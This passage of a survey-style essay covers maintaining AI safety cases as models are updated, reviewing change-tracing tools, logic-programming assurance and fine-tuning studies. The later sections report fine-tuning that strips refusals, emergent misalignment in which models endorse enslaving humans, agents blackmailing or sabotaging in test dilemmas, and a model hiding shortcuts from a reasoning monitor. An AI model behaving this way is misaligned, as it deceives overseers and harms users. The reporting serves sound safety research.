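In practice, engineers did most of this work without such techniques. For *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (2016), de la Vara, Borg and colleagues surveyed 97 practitioners in 28 countries. When source code changed, 31.5% of those who answered assessed the impact entirely by hand. The share was 56.1% for changes to safety cases and 68.1% for changes to assumptions and operating conditions, the highest of the 14 kinds of document in the survey. The paper cites the Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996, as a case where engineers failed to manage a change in assumptions.

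Also, 28.8% said that changes had affected their safety cases in few projects or none, which is odd because safety cases consist largely of references to other documents. Perhaps engineers made most changes before anyone wrote the safety case, or the changes didn't affect it. De la Vara and colleagues also suspect that many companies weren't keeping their safety cases up to date.

In their 2021 systematic review, *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima found 65 papers from the previous two decades that described 26 approaches to maintaining safety cases.

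| Finding | Approaches, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Flags only the elements that a change hits directly | 15 |
| Also follows the knock-on effects | 8 |
| Generates the argument again instead of tracing the change | 3 |
| Measures the size of the effect | 2 |
| Gives no guidance on updating the safety case | 9 |

Most of the approaches produced false alarms, and the rest covered only particular kinds of change or system. The fault-tree method, for example, handles only changes in hardware failure rates. None of the 26 approaches handled changes in assumptions about a system's surroundings, so an engineer had to check by hand everything that depended on such an assumption. This gap is serious for a case like the invented one, where fine-tuning does its damage through assumptions A2 and A4.

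The review provides much less information about missed invalidations. Cârlan and colleagues define accuracy as having no false alarms, so a tool that never flagged anything would count as perfectly accurate. Kokaly and colleagues say their algorithm misses no affected element, but that guarantee depends on people having entered every link correctly.

Some later tools also leave the final decision to an engineer. fortiss' *Assurance Case Maintenance* describes one such tool, ExplicitCase. When a user marks an element as challenged, it turns red, and the elements that the challenge may affect turn yellow. A safety engineer then reviews the yellow elements.

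### Compared with relabelling

A truth maintenance system labels each claim IN or OUT, whereas these tools flag claims for an engineer to review. In the first version of the invented case, relabelling after the fine-tune put C1 OUT and kept T IN. Kelly and McDermid's rules flag both claims. Neither has a definite status until an engineer has reviewed it, and the model may be in service in the meantime.

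The engineers' diagrams lack recorded justifications, so they don't show whether the support that remains is enough. Kokaly and colleagues add this information in one of their six techniques. If a claim needs only one of its supports, their algorithm doesn't send the claim for rechecking as long as the change leaves at least one support untouched. They concede that the claim may still deserve less confidence than before.

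Kelly and McDermid's procedure also can't restore C1 automatically if the developer returns to the old weights. An engineer with a goal structure has to go through the recovery phase, whereas a truth maintenance system can restore the claim by itself. The notes that explain why a change had no impact don't update automatically either. Suppose an engineer writes that a fine-tune doesn't affect C1 because the training data contained no computer code, and a colleague later finds code in the data. Nothing connects that discovery to the note. In a dependency record, the engineer could enter the same reason as a carry-over argument that lists "the training data contained no code" as an assumption, and C1 would lose that support as soon as someone withdrew the assumption.

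But the engineers' pessimistic method can help reveal omissions in the record. Its rules flag T, so someone has to decide whether C2 is enough, and a careful engineer may then notice the link between A4 and the weights that the first version of the record left out. A developer could combine the two methods by relabelling automatically and having an engineer review every claim that survives with less support than before.

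## 2013 to 2026: safety arguments that software can check again

Software can follow the arrows in a GSN or CAE diagram, but it can't tell from the sentences in the boxes whether a claim still holds, and it can't repeat the tests that support the claim. To automate more of this work, researchers wrote safety arguments in logic programming languages, in which a program is a list of if-then rules. After a change, the developer reruns the program, which either rebuilds the argument or shows which step failed.

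### Building the argument from a design

*Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) generates the argument from a model of the system's design, in this case a drone. The model lists the drone's software and hardware and the connections between them. The user writes general rules, and the tool applies each rule to every part of the design that it fits, so a few rules can produce a large argument. Under one rule, a program's memory counts as protected if the program runs on seL4, an operating system kernel that enforces the protection.

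Another set of rules supports the claim that the drone's motor controller receives only messages that have passed through a decryption component. In one version of the design, a safety controller could send messages that bypassed that component. The tool marked the claim as failed, although nobody had changed the rules. Gacek and colleagues later moved the argument to the full design, which had seven times as many software components. They had to change very few rules, mainly the message rules, which didn't work for data that flowed in loops.

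A Resolute rule gives one sufficient reason for a claim, but there may be others that nobody has written down. Failing to prove a claim is therefore not evidence against it, and Resolute doesn't let a rule rely on such a failure. A rule can still use "not" in front of a computation, such as a check of which memory chip a program uses, because a computation always gives a definite answer.

The same distinction determines which statements can safely go on an out-list in a truth maintenance system. In the invented cyber case, U ("the weights have changed since the test") can go on one if software compares the fingerprints at every release. "Someone has found a way around the filter" is a poor choice because it would also be OUT if nobody had looked.

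### Rules that run the tests

Resolute reruns outside analyses whenever a rule needs them, while the Evidential Tool Bus, which dates from 2013, compares timestamps and reruns only the analyses that are out of date. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) applies the tool to an automated valet-parking system. The car drives itself from a drop-off zone to a free space and brakes if it detects an obstacle. It must not collide with a pedestrian while moving. The obstacle detector is a machine-learning model that the developer may retrain with data from the road, so the safety case faces much the same problem as one for a fine-tuned language model.

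Sorokin and colleagues drew the argument as a diagram of numbered goals and translated the goals into Datalog, a simple logic programming language. This is the rule for goal G2:

```
g2_reqs(Reqs, Specs) :-
    g6_req_validation(Reqs),
    g7_req_formalisation(Reqs, Specs).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the comma means "and". G2 holds if the requirements are valid (G6) and are translated into formal specifications (G7). `Reqs` stands for the requirements, which the developer supplies, and `Specs` for the specifications that G7 produces. The top goal, G1, requires G2 together with G3, which covers the safety of the separate components, and G4, which covers the whole system.

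The lowest-level goals in the argument call tools. G11 calls OpenSBT, which searches simulated traffic scenarios for ones in which the car fails. A short wrapper program passes OpenSBT its inputs, saves the failing scenarios and the recorded movements, and adds a claim to a database. The tool bus identifies each saved file by a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, so an altered file gets a different hash. If every goal succeeds, the tool bus returns the full list of claims. Otherwise, it identifies the step that failed. Each company involved can run its own tools on its own computers.

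### When the requirements change

Suppose the engineers edit the requirements. The tool bus uses the rules to find the affected goals and treats them in two ways:

| Effect | Goals | What the tool bus does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | G1, G2, G6, G7 | Always runs them again |
| Indirect | G3, G4, G8, G9, G10 | Runs them again only if the first group's results have changed |

The directly affected goals take the requirements as an input, while the others take the specifications. If the engineers only corrected a spelling mistake, G7 should produce the same specifications as before, and the remaining results can be kept. Jaradat and Graydon's input manifests would have raised a false alarm in this case.

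This saving depends on tools that give identical outputs when nothing important has changed. A language model's word choices are partly random, so two runs of a hacking test on the same weights would rarely produce identical transcripts, and a developer who compared their hashes would almost always see a change. It would be better to pass on only whether the score was below the threshold.

The list of indirectly affected goals also looks incomplete. It omits the scenario tests (G11) and two kinds of monitoring (G12 and G13), which also take the specifications as an input in the published rules. Sorokin and colleagues may have shortened the example, but an engineer who relied on the list could keep a simulation result that applied only to the old requirements.

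The developer of the invented cyber case could write C1 in the same form:

```
c1(Weights) :-
    e1_low_score(Weights),
    a1_full_ability(Weights).
```

Every line of the rule refers to the same weights, so a test of one model can't support a claim about another. The developer no longer needs to assume A2, that the deployed weights are the tested weights. When the developer asks whether C1 holds for the fine-tuned weights, the tool bus finds no score for those weights and runs the hacking test. But no tool can establish A1, that the test drew out the model's full ability, so C1 stays unsupported until someone has checked that the prompts suit the new model.

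### What the valet-parking study left open

Sorokin and colleagues found it manageable to write and check the rules by hand for a simple argument, but they expect a full safety case to need many more. They hope to generate the rules from GSN diagrams, and they had not yet connected all the tools a complete case would require. They did not show that individual claims were valid, for example by estimating how likely OpenSBT was to have missed a failing scenario. They give no figures for the time saved, and their diagrams leave out GSN's symbols for assumptions.

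The published wrapper for OpenSBT appears to contain two mistakes. It adds the claim for G11 as soon as the tool finishes, without checking whether the car failed in any scenario, so the claim shows only that the test ran. It also reads the specifications and the permitted driving conditions from the same input. If engineers changed the driving conditions, the tool bus would trigger a new test, but the test would not reflect the change. The code is only an illustration, but a working system with these mistakes would repeat them after every update and present the claim as established each time.

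*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) links a safety case for an underwater vehicle to the engineers' design files and automatically traces changes in those files to the claims. It also describes a prototype that evaluates a safety case with data collected while the system is running.

### Doubts as part of the argument

A developer also needs a way to record reasons for not believing a claim. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made this a central part of their method for writing safety cases, which they introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It builds on CAE but allows only five kinds of argument step, and each claim should follow from the statements beneath it almost as strictly as in a proof. The developer also searches for defeaters, the recorded doubts that can cancel a justification. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes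 three kinds by what they attack:

| Defeater | What it attacks | Example from the cyber case |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A claim | An attacker got serious help from the model, so T is false. |
| Undermining | Evidence | The grading script marked successful attacks as failures, so E1 is unreliable. |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The weights have changed, so C1 may be false even though E1 is accurate. |

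A fine-tune is thus an undercutting defeater for C1.

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby's software lets users attach a defeater, or doubt, to any part of an argument (*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, 2024). Until someone investigates the doubt, the software labels that part "unsupported", along with every claim that relies on it, up to the top claim. If the investigation confirms the doubt, the developer has to change the argument or the system, or accept a small remaining risk and record the decision. If the doubt turns out to be wrong, the developer can keep it with the refutation for future reviewers.

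This strict rule could leave a developer with many open doubts after each update. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) therefore recommends investigating the most significant ones first, including threats that emerge after deployment.

The software treats each step as sound until someone attaches a defeater, much as Doyle's meeting stays on Wednesday until someone objects. But Bloomfield and colleagues use this only to show which parts of the case are open to question, not to draw conclusions from conflicting statements, which is the usual purpose of non-monotonic logic. They expect defeaters to be active only briefly, while people are writing or reviewing the case.

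When a model changes every few weeks, doubts that were resolved can return. Suppose testers find that the filter misses harmful answers written in code words, and the developer fixes the filter. The software lets the developer mark this doubt, or defeater, as addressed, and then treats it as a comment. If a fine-tuned model later uses different code words, the software does not reopen the defeater.

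Bloomfield and colleagues also describe the option of replacing the argument for the doubt with one that refutes it for the repaired system. This takes more work but suits a changing model better. If the refutation depends on a test of the old model's answers, it loses that support after the fine-tune and the doubt becomes active again.

### Translating a case for a solver

Answer set programming is a kind of logic programming that looks for stable models, which correspond to the acceptable labellings in Doyle's system. Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, use it to check Assurance 2.0 cases. For each statement, the author records an object, a property and an environment. In "the ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment", for example, the object is the drone software ArduCopter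 and the property is fitness for purpose. A language model can suggest these entries, though Murugesan and colleagues describe this feature as limited so far. The software then translates the case:

| Part of the safety case | Part of the program |
|---|---|
| Top claim | A query, which the solver tries to prove |
| Argument step | A rule |
| Sub-claim or side-claim | A condition in a rule |
| Evidence | A fact |
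| Defeater | A negated condition in a rule |

The solver, called s(CASP), has two kinds of negation. The difference matters for C1 in the version of the cyber case that uses U:

```
c1 :- e1, a1, not u.
c1 :- e1, a1, -u.
```

The rule can be written in two ways. With `not u`, C1 holds as long as the solver can't prove that the weights have changed. An out-list works the same way and has the same drawback. With `-u`, C1 holds only if the program can prove that the weights have not changed. The published translation writes defeaters with a minus sign. Read literally, this requires someone to refute a doubt before the claim can stand, which matches the strict rule in Assurance 2.0. For C1, the stricter form has the same effect as keeping A2 on an in-list, because the claim then needs a successful fingerprint check.

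The solver works backwards from the query, so it examines only the relevant parts of the case. If it can't prove the top claim, the developer can run the opposite query and get an explanation that lists the unresolved defeaters. Murugesan and colleagues also check the content of the case. Some of these checks involve "theories", their term for reusable pieces of argument that experts have reviewed separately.

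| Check | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Consistency | One statement says the software has no vulnerabilities, and another says it has residual security risks. |
| Adequacy | The case never shows that the software is "innocuous", which the top claim requires. |
| Completeness | Every assessment should be finished, but the case doesn't say so for the security assessment. |
| Correct use of a theory | The properties in the case don't match those in the theory. |
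| Compatibility of theories | Two theories apply to different levels of required safety. |

People have to write most of these rules. The solver can detect the conflict between "no vulnerabilities" and "residual security risks" only because someone wrote a rule saying that they conflict. It can then apply the same rules to every later version of the case, which is useful when developers make many small edits.

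Murugesan and colleagues are also exploring a way to find defeaters automatically, using pairs of rules that refer to each other through negation. Such loops were a defect in Doyle's system, but here they let the solver test an assumption as true and as false, and search for a combination that makes the top claim fail.

Murugesan and colleagues report good feedback from people who write and evaluate safety cases in aviation and nuclear power, but not how many errors the solver found that human reviewers had missed.

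### Keeping track of doubts

A negated condition in a program doesn't record who raised a doubt, why, or when to review it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for this information in *Defeater Cards*. They reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 requirements for documenting such doubts, known as defeaters. Each card records which statement the doubt affects, who raised it, the reasoning and assumptions behind it, the measures taken against it, and any remaining risk. It also has a version number and a status, such as open, mitigated or residual.

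Two of the requirements concern model updates. A card should link the doubt to the system version in which it was found, and it should list what would require a new evaluation. A card for the cyber case could record doubt about whether the filter will catch harmful answers phrased in an unfamiliar way, with "any change to the weights" as the reason to re-evaluate.

Gohar and colleagues filled in one card for a drone that has to detect other aircraft. The drone's safety argument assumed that combining several sensors made detection more reliable, but badly calibrated sensors could reinforce each other's errors. They filled in a second card for a circuit made of DNA, whose timing drifted in the laboratory. Filling in the cards revealed assumptions that the original arguments had left unstated.

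The cards are mostly free text, so software can't act on them as written. In the drone card, the field for events and triggers should give reasons to review the card, but it contains "near-horizon glare", the condition in which the fault appears. The card also labels the affected claim C3.2, while the accompanying text calls it G1.2. A program that stored the link between the card and the claim could reject a label that didn't match. Developers could add such links and still keep the explanations in ordinary language.

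Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones to make a case look thoroughly tested. Filling in every field of a card also takes time, and Gohar and colleagues haven't yet studied how people use the cards in practice.

### Is the formal version worth having?

Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments*, the most thorough criticism of this approach, surveys twenty papers that proposed putting safety or similar arguments into formal notation. Six of the papers claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusions, but none gave substantial evidence for this.

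Graydon's main objection is that a computer checks only the form of an argument. In one example, a program receives the rules that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank. It correctly deduces that the Desert Bank is next to a river, although a human reader sees at once that "bank" has two meanings.

The phrase "the model" can cause the same confusion in a safety case, because it may mean the March weights in the evidence and the April weights in the claim. A program can catch this mistake if every statement names a version, as in the rule for `c1(Weights)`. That is a good reason to formalize the parts of a safety case that depend on versions, even if the rest stays in ordinary language.

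Most mistakes in safety arguments are harder to catch this way. Graydon cites an earlier review of three real arguments, in which William Greenwell and colleagues found 45 errors of seven kinds. The most common was giving reasons that didn't fit the claim, which happened 16 times. There were also ten cases of ambiguous language and five of missing key evidence. None of the seven kinds was strictly an error of logical form. An engineer can always enter a bad step as a rule, and the computer will apply it without detecting the mistake. One such rule would be that software will meet its deadlines because it has passed a code review and some tests.

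Graydon thinks people need to review more than the premises, even if a computer checks the logic. For example, a measured running time can be accurate but useless if the test ran without interruptions and the real system has many. Reviewers can see this only if they know what the argument uses the figure for. A formal version can make such problems harder to spot, because managers and many engineers don't read formal logic. Graydon proposes experiments to measure these drawbacks and to find out how often human reviewers miss errors in logical form, which nobody knew at the time.

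These criticisms mainly concern whether formal notation makes an argument more convincing. Someone tracking model updates only needs to know which claims a change has affected, and a program can help with that even if it never finds a fallacy. But Graydon's demand for evidence still applies, because neither the valet-parking study nor the work on answer set programming measured how many affected claims the software found or missed.

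Assurance 2.0 also requires people to judge the premises. Bloomfield and colleagues separate validity, meaning that the steps fit together, from soundness, which also requires the premises to be true. Software checks validity. People read the explanation attached to each step, and if they don't believe it, they add a doubt, called a defeater. The software shows which claims the doubt affects. The statements stay in ordinary language, so managers can still read them.

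Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, add two safeguards against valid arguments with weak premises. The evidence must be strong enough to pass a set threshold, and developers must look for defeaters until they are confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. They must also record the risks they decide to accept. These safeguards reasonably answer the criticism that the method ignores premises, but they rely on people to find the missing evidence, and Greenwell's two reviewers each overlooked errors that the other had found.

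Bloomfield and Rushby also doubt that the method can establish much about a machine-learning system that has already been built. A safety case should explain why a system is safe, and such systems may lack a design that could provide the reasons. Their alternative is to place the system inside a larger one whose safety depends very little on it. In the cyber case, that would mean relying on the filter rather than on the model's lack of ability. But if the filter is also a machine-learning model, the developer has the same difficulty explaining why it works.

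## 2023 to 2026: what fine-tuning and other updates do to measured safety

Change-tracing tools follow the links people have recorded and treat anything unlinked as unaffected. Engineers can defend this for a car's sliding door because they know which parts connect to it. Nobody has a parts list like that for a language model, and fine-tuning on customer-service conversations can adjust the same weights that make the model refuse to write malware. Only experiments can show whether an update changed anything besides the behavior the developer set out to change.

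### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Early experiments suggested that the effects often spread further. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models on Alpaca and Dolly, public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through the data, they sent the models harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the replies.

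| Model | Training data | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The two starting figures for each model differ because each collection came with its own system prompt. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the topics where safety fell most. Qi and colleagues also mixed refusal examples into the Alpaca data. With 500 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the original 5.5%, and using 1,000 did no better.

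People can also deliberately remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. In *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) found no method guaranteed to prevent this. They want customers to know that safeguards may not survive even well-meant fine-tuning.

Henderson and colleagues think that fine-tuning mostly removes refusals and reveals behavior that was already there. If they are right, this matters for C1, the claim that the model in the invented cyber case lacks the ability to give serious help. A fine-tune that weakened the model's refusals could raise its score on the hacking test without teaching it anything about hacking, if the score was low partly because the model refused some exercises. The evidence for C1 would be stronger if the testers had measured a version of the model that didn't refuse.

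### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behavior that seems unrelated to the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported this effect in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. When asked harmless questions unrelated to code, it also praised Nazi ideology, gave dangerous advice and wrote that AI should enslave humans.

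Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. They measured it with eight questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had GPT-4o rate the harm in each answer. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect. Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions to test for this misalignment, so 20% is not the rate a customer would see, and they acknowledge that the questions may not predict practical harm.

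Training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. If a developer logged each update only as "6,000 coding examples", the log would not show which one was harmful.

Rerunning a refusal test wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the insecure-code models typically still refused explicit harmful requests. Comparison models that no longer refused harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned, so loss of refusals and broad misalignment need separate tests.

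Later work has narrowed down when the effect appears:

- It doesn't require code. Betley and colleagues cite experiments with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports recommendations that produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.
- The format of the question matters. Asking for answers in the form of Python code raised the rate, even in models that had seemed unaffected in ordinary conversation. A model could pass a test in chat and fail when a customer's software requests structured output.
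- The proportion of bad data matters. In one experiment, at least 75% of the code examples had to be insecure. Further training on harmless examples reduced the misalignment.
- The training schedule seems to matter less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied it and found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

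Researchers have also looked for ways to teach a narrow task without the broad effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mentions a method that adds a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

How much a model's measured safety changes depends on the test. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after Llama-3.3-70B was fine-tuned on risky financial data, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, while its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

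Most of these experiments used data that researchers deliberately made harmful, often with another language model. They show that a narrow update can have broad effects, but give little evidence of how often ordinary updates do.

### The same recipe, different scores

A developer needs to know how much a score varies anyway before blaming an update for a change in it. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, using two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each model on 14,624 pairs of instructions and answers from Dolly and, separately, on the same number from Alpaca. Each run lasted five epochs, and they saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after each epoch. They repeated each run five times with a different random seed, which sets the random choices made during training.

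Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two models on two data sets, using five seeds for each combination and saving a checkpoint after each of five epochs, which gave 100 checkpoints. Another experiment, which trained Llama on its own answers, added 50 more. They tested all 150 on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that the model fulfills, as judged by another language model.

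Fine-tuning on the original data raised the score substantially for both models and both data sets, but the amount depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests, even though the data and settings were identical. A developer with a limit of 0.80 would have accepted one of these models and rejected the other.

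Testing a single checkpoint five times also gave different scores, and the spread was generally wider after fine-tuning than before. In one example, a fine-tuned Llama model scolded the user for requesting insults about Asian students, then wrote the insults when given the same request again. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average score slightly and had no clear effect on Mistral's. A researcher who used only one seed could have reached a different conclusion about Llama.

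The score also counts how often a model complies, not how bad its answers are. Fraser and colleagues used a tool to rate the toxicity of answers that fulfilled hate-speech requests. Fine-tuning on Dolly made Mistral's answers more toxic on average. Llama fulfilled more requests, but its average toxicity changed much less.

The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its footnotes link to the versions released without that training. If Fraser and colleagues used those versions, the models had fewer safeguards to lose, and part of the increase may come from their learning to follow instructions, though this wouldn't explain the differences between seeds.

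For a safety case, the seed result means that a score applies only to the exact weights that were tested. Retraining on the same data with the same settings produces a new model, which a fingerprint check on the weights would detect. An entry that recorded only the data and settings would not show the change.

### Opposite answers from two benchmarks

Repeating a test shows how much its result varies, but not whether a different test would give the same result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on five harmless data sets, using four LoRA configurations for each combination. They then sent the models 1,840 unsafe requests from four benchmarks.

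The benchmarks conflicted most clearly on Llama-3.1-8B after it was fine-tuned on GSM8k, a set of school math problems. The fine-tuned model scored well below its parent in harmfulness on SORRY-Bench, but above it on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 requests chosen because they were plainly harmful. The same program, Llama Guard, judged both sets of answers, so the conflict came from the choice of questions.

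A developer could therefore have supported either the claim "the new model is at least as safe as the old one" or its opposite by choosing which benchmark to cite. Such a claim should name the test behind it. If the developer wants to make a broader claim and the tests conflict, it makes sense to act on the worse result until someone explains the difference.

The choice of judge can matter as much. When Llama-3.2-1B was fine-tuned on Alpaca, the harmfulness rate measured by Llama Guard fell between the first and fifth epochs, while a judge that checked only for compliance recorded an overall rise.

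After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen models began to answer safety questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard wrongly labeled many of those letters unsafe. Qwen-3-8B's measured harmfulness rose from 6.8% to 35.8%, but these mistakes probably account for at least part of the increase. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend pairing every safety score with a measure of whether the answers are coherent.

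An input manifest, the list of everything used to produce a test result, would miss this kind of failure because the judge's version number hasn't changed. The judge fails because the model now writes answers unlike those the judge was built to grade. A dependency record can cover this by adding the assumption that the judge can grade this model's answers, which lapses whenever the model's weights change.

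### Better scores with less support

An update can also improve a test result while making it weaker evidence of safety. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, a model working as an agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

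The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the assistant behaved well. The rate of misbehavior on the test fell only to 15%. When they rewrote the training answers to include more ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3%, and with more data it fell to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

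A different data set contained conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. About 3 million tokens (words or word fragments) of these conversations improved the test result as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The data set also produced the best overall result for misaligned behavior on an older version of the audit. Two versions of the model could therefore have the same low score on the test, but the score would be a much better guide to how one of them behaves outside it.

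The difference lies in the assumption, which a developer might not think to record, that the model hasn't trained on cases resembling the test. Once it has, the score still describes those cases accurately but gives much less support to a claim about other situations. In a dependency record, "the training data included cases like the test" could go on the justification's out-list, and the claim would then lapse even if the score improved. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it in general.

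Training can also accidentally break the link between a model's written reasoning and its behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

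Suppose a developer had claimed in a safety case that the model rarely takes shortcuts, based on a monitor that reads its reasoning. After this run, the monitor would have shown a large improvement while missing a larger share of the shortcuts. The claim assumes that the model writes down what it is doing, and the penalty had taught the model to do so less often. For this reason, Google avoids penalizing what its models write in their reasoning. A developer relying on such a monitor should record which training signals could affect the reasoning, and check the monitor against shortcuts found in some other way.

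### Updates that outsiders see only by testing again

Unlike Anthropic and Google, which could examine their own training runs, a customer or independent researcher usually has only the model's answers. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) compared answers that four hosted models gave a few weeks apart. Their benchmark, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, contains 398 hazardous biology requests that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. They sent each request ten times, first in May 2026 and again on July 2, with the same wording and grading.

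| Model | Hazardous requests refused, May | Hazardous requests refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

Three of the four scores changed by 12 points or more with no change in model name. The share of harmless requests each model answered changed by only about two points, so a customer asking ordinary biology questions would probably have noticed no difference.

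SecureBio now runs the benchmark regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless requests on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5, while still refusing nearly 99% of the hazardous ones. Grok 4.7's refusal rate fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. Most other models held steady.

The form of a refusal can show whether a change happened in the model or in a filter at the API, the interface that passes requests to the model. The model may decline in its own words, or the filter may block the exchange. In May, none of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals were API blocks, and in July almost all were. SecureBio takes this as a sign of a new or stricter filter rather than a change in the model. It also attributes the shifts in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 to API blocks.

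In the invented cyber case, that would suggest that A3 (the deployed filter is the tested filter) has failed and A2 (the deployed weights are the tested weights) still holds. It isn't proof, because a developer could change the filter and the weights at once, and the filter could hide the change in the model. But an outsider can use it to decide which assumption to question first.

A safety case that relies on refusals by another company's model should give that evidence an expiry date. A GPT-5.5 result from May would have overstated the model's July refusal rate by 15 points. The date depends on how often the provider makes changes, which a regular public test can help establish.

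### Results that carried over

In other experiments, safety changed very little. In their extra experiment, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. Its harmfulness rose much less than after training on the original answers, and fell slightly at first with the Dolly questions. The researchers conclude that new content causes most of the damage, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning. A developer could use this to argue that a safety claim carries over to an update whose data closely resemble what the model already writes.

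Such an argument also has to cover where the data came from. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers. Researchers removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That training could still cause misalignment, even though a reviewer who read the remaining numbers would probably have approved them.

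Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, and the model's harmfulness fell. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning. A customer could cite this result, but it depends on a process that the customer can't inspect and OpenAI can change.

Of the models Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, the two with 8 billion parameters generally finished fine-tuning about as harmful as they began, although their scores often worsened in the first epochs. This is encouraging for ordinary fine-tuning. But the average can stay the same even if a model starts to refuse some requests and fulfill others, so a developer who cares about one topic, such as cyberattacks, needs the results for that topic.

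Safety improvements can also survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a small Claude model on documents about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and then applied reinforcement learning. The safety improvement from the documents lasted throughout the reinforcement learning. However, they chose tasks that reward harmless behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that the improvement would survive training for another purpose, such as writing code.

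A model's earlier training affects how it responds to an update. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values. Even if many fine-tunes of one model have been harmless, that is therefore weak evidence that the same fine-tunes will be harmless on its successor.

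Some effects may eventually be predictable. Zhang and colleagues measured a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a question, before narrow fine-tuning. These measurements helped to predict how well aligned the model's answer to that question would be afterward. A developer could use them to decide which questions to test first, but a prediction from one kind of training data isn't a substitute for testing.

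### Which claims can count as local

Whether a claim can stand without a new test depends on what it describes and which part of the system changed.

| What the claim describes | After a change to the weights | After a change to the filter alone |
|---|---|---|
| The result of an old test | Stands | Stands |
| What the model is able to do | Needs a new test or a carry-over argument | Stands, if the testers bypassed the filter |
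| How the model behaves, such as its refusals or honesty | Needs a new test | Stands, if the testers bypassed the filter |
| What the filter does with a given text | Stands | Needs a new test |
| What gets through the whole system | Needs a new test | Needs a new test |

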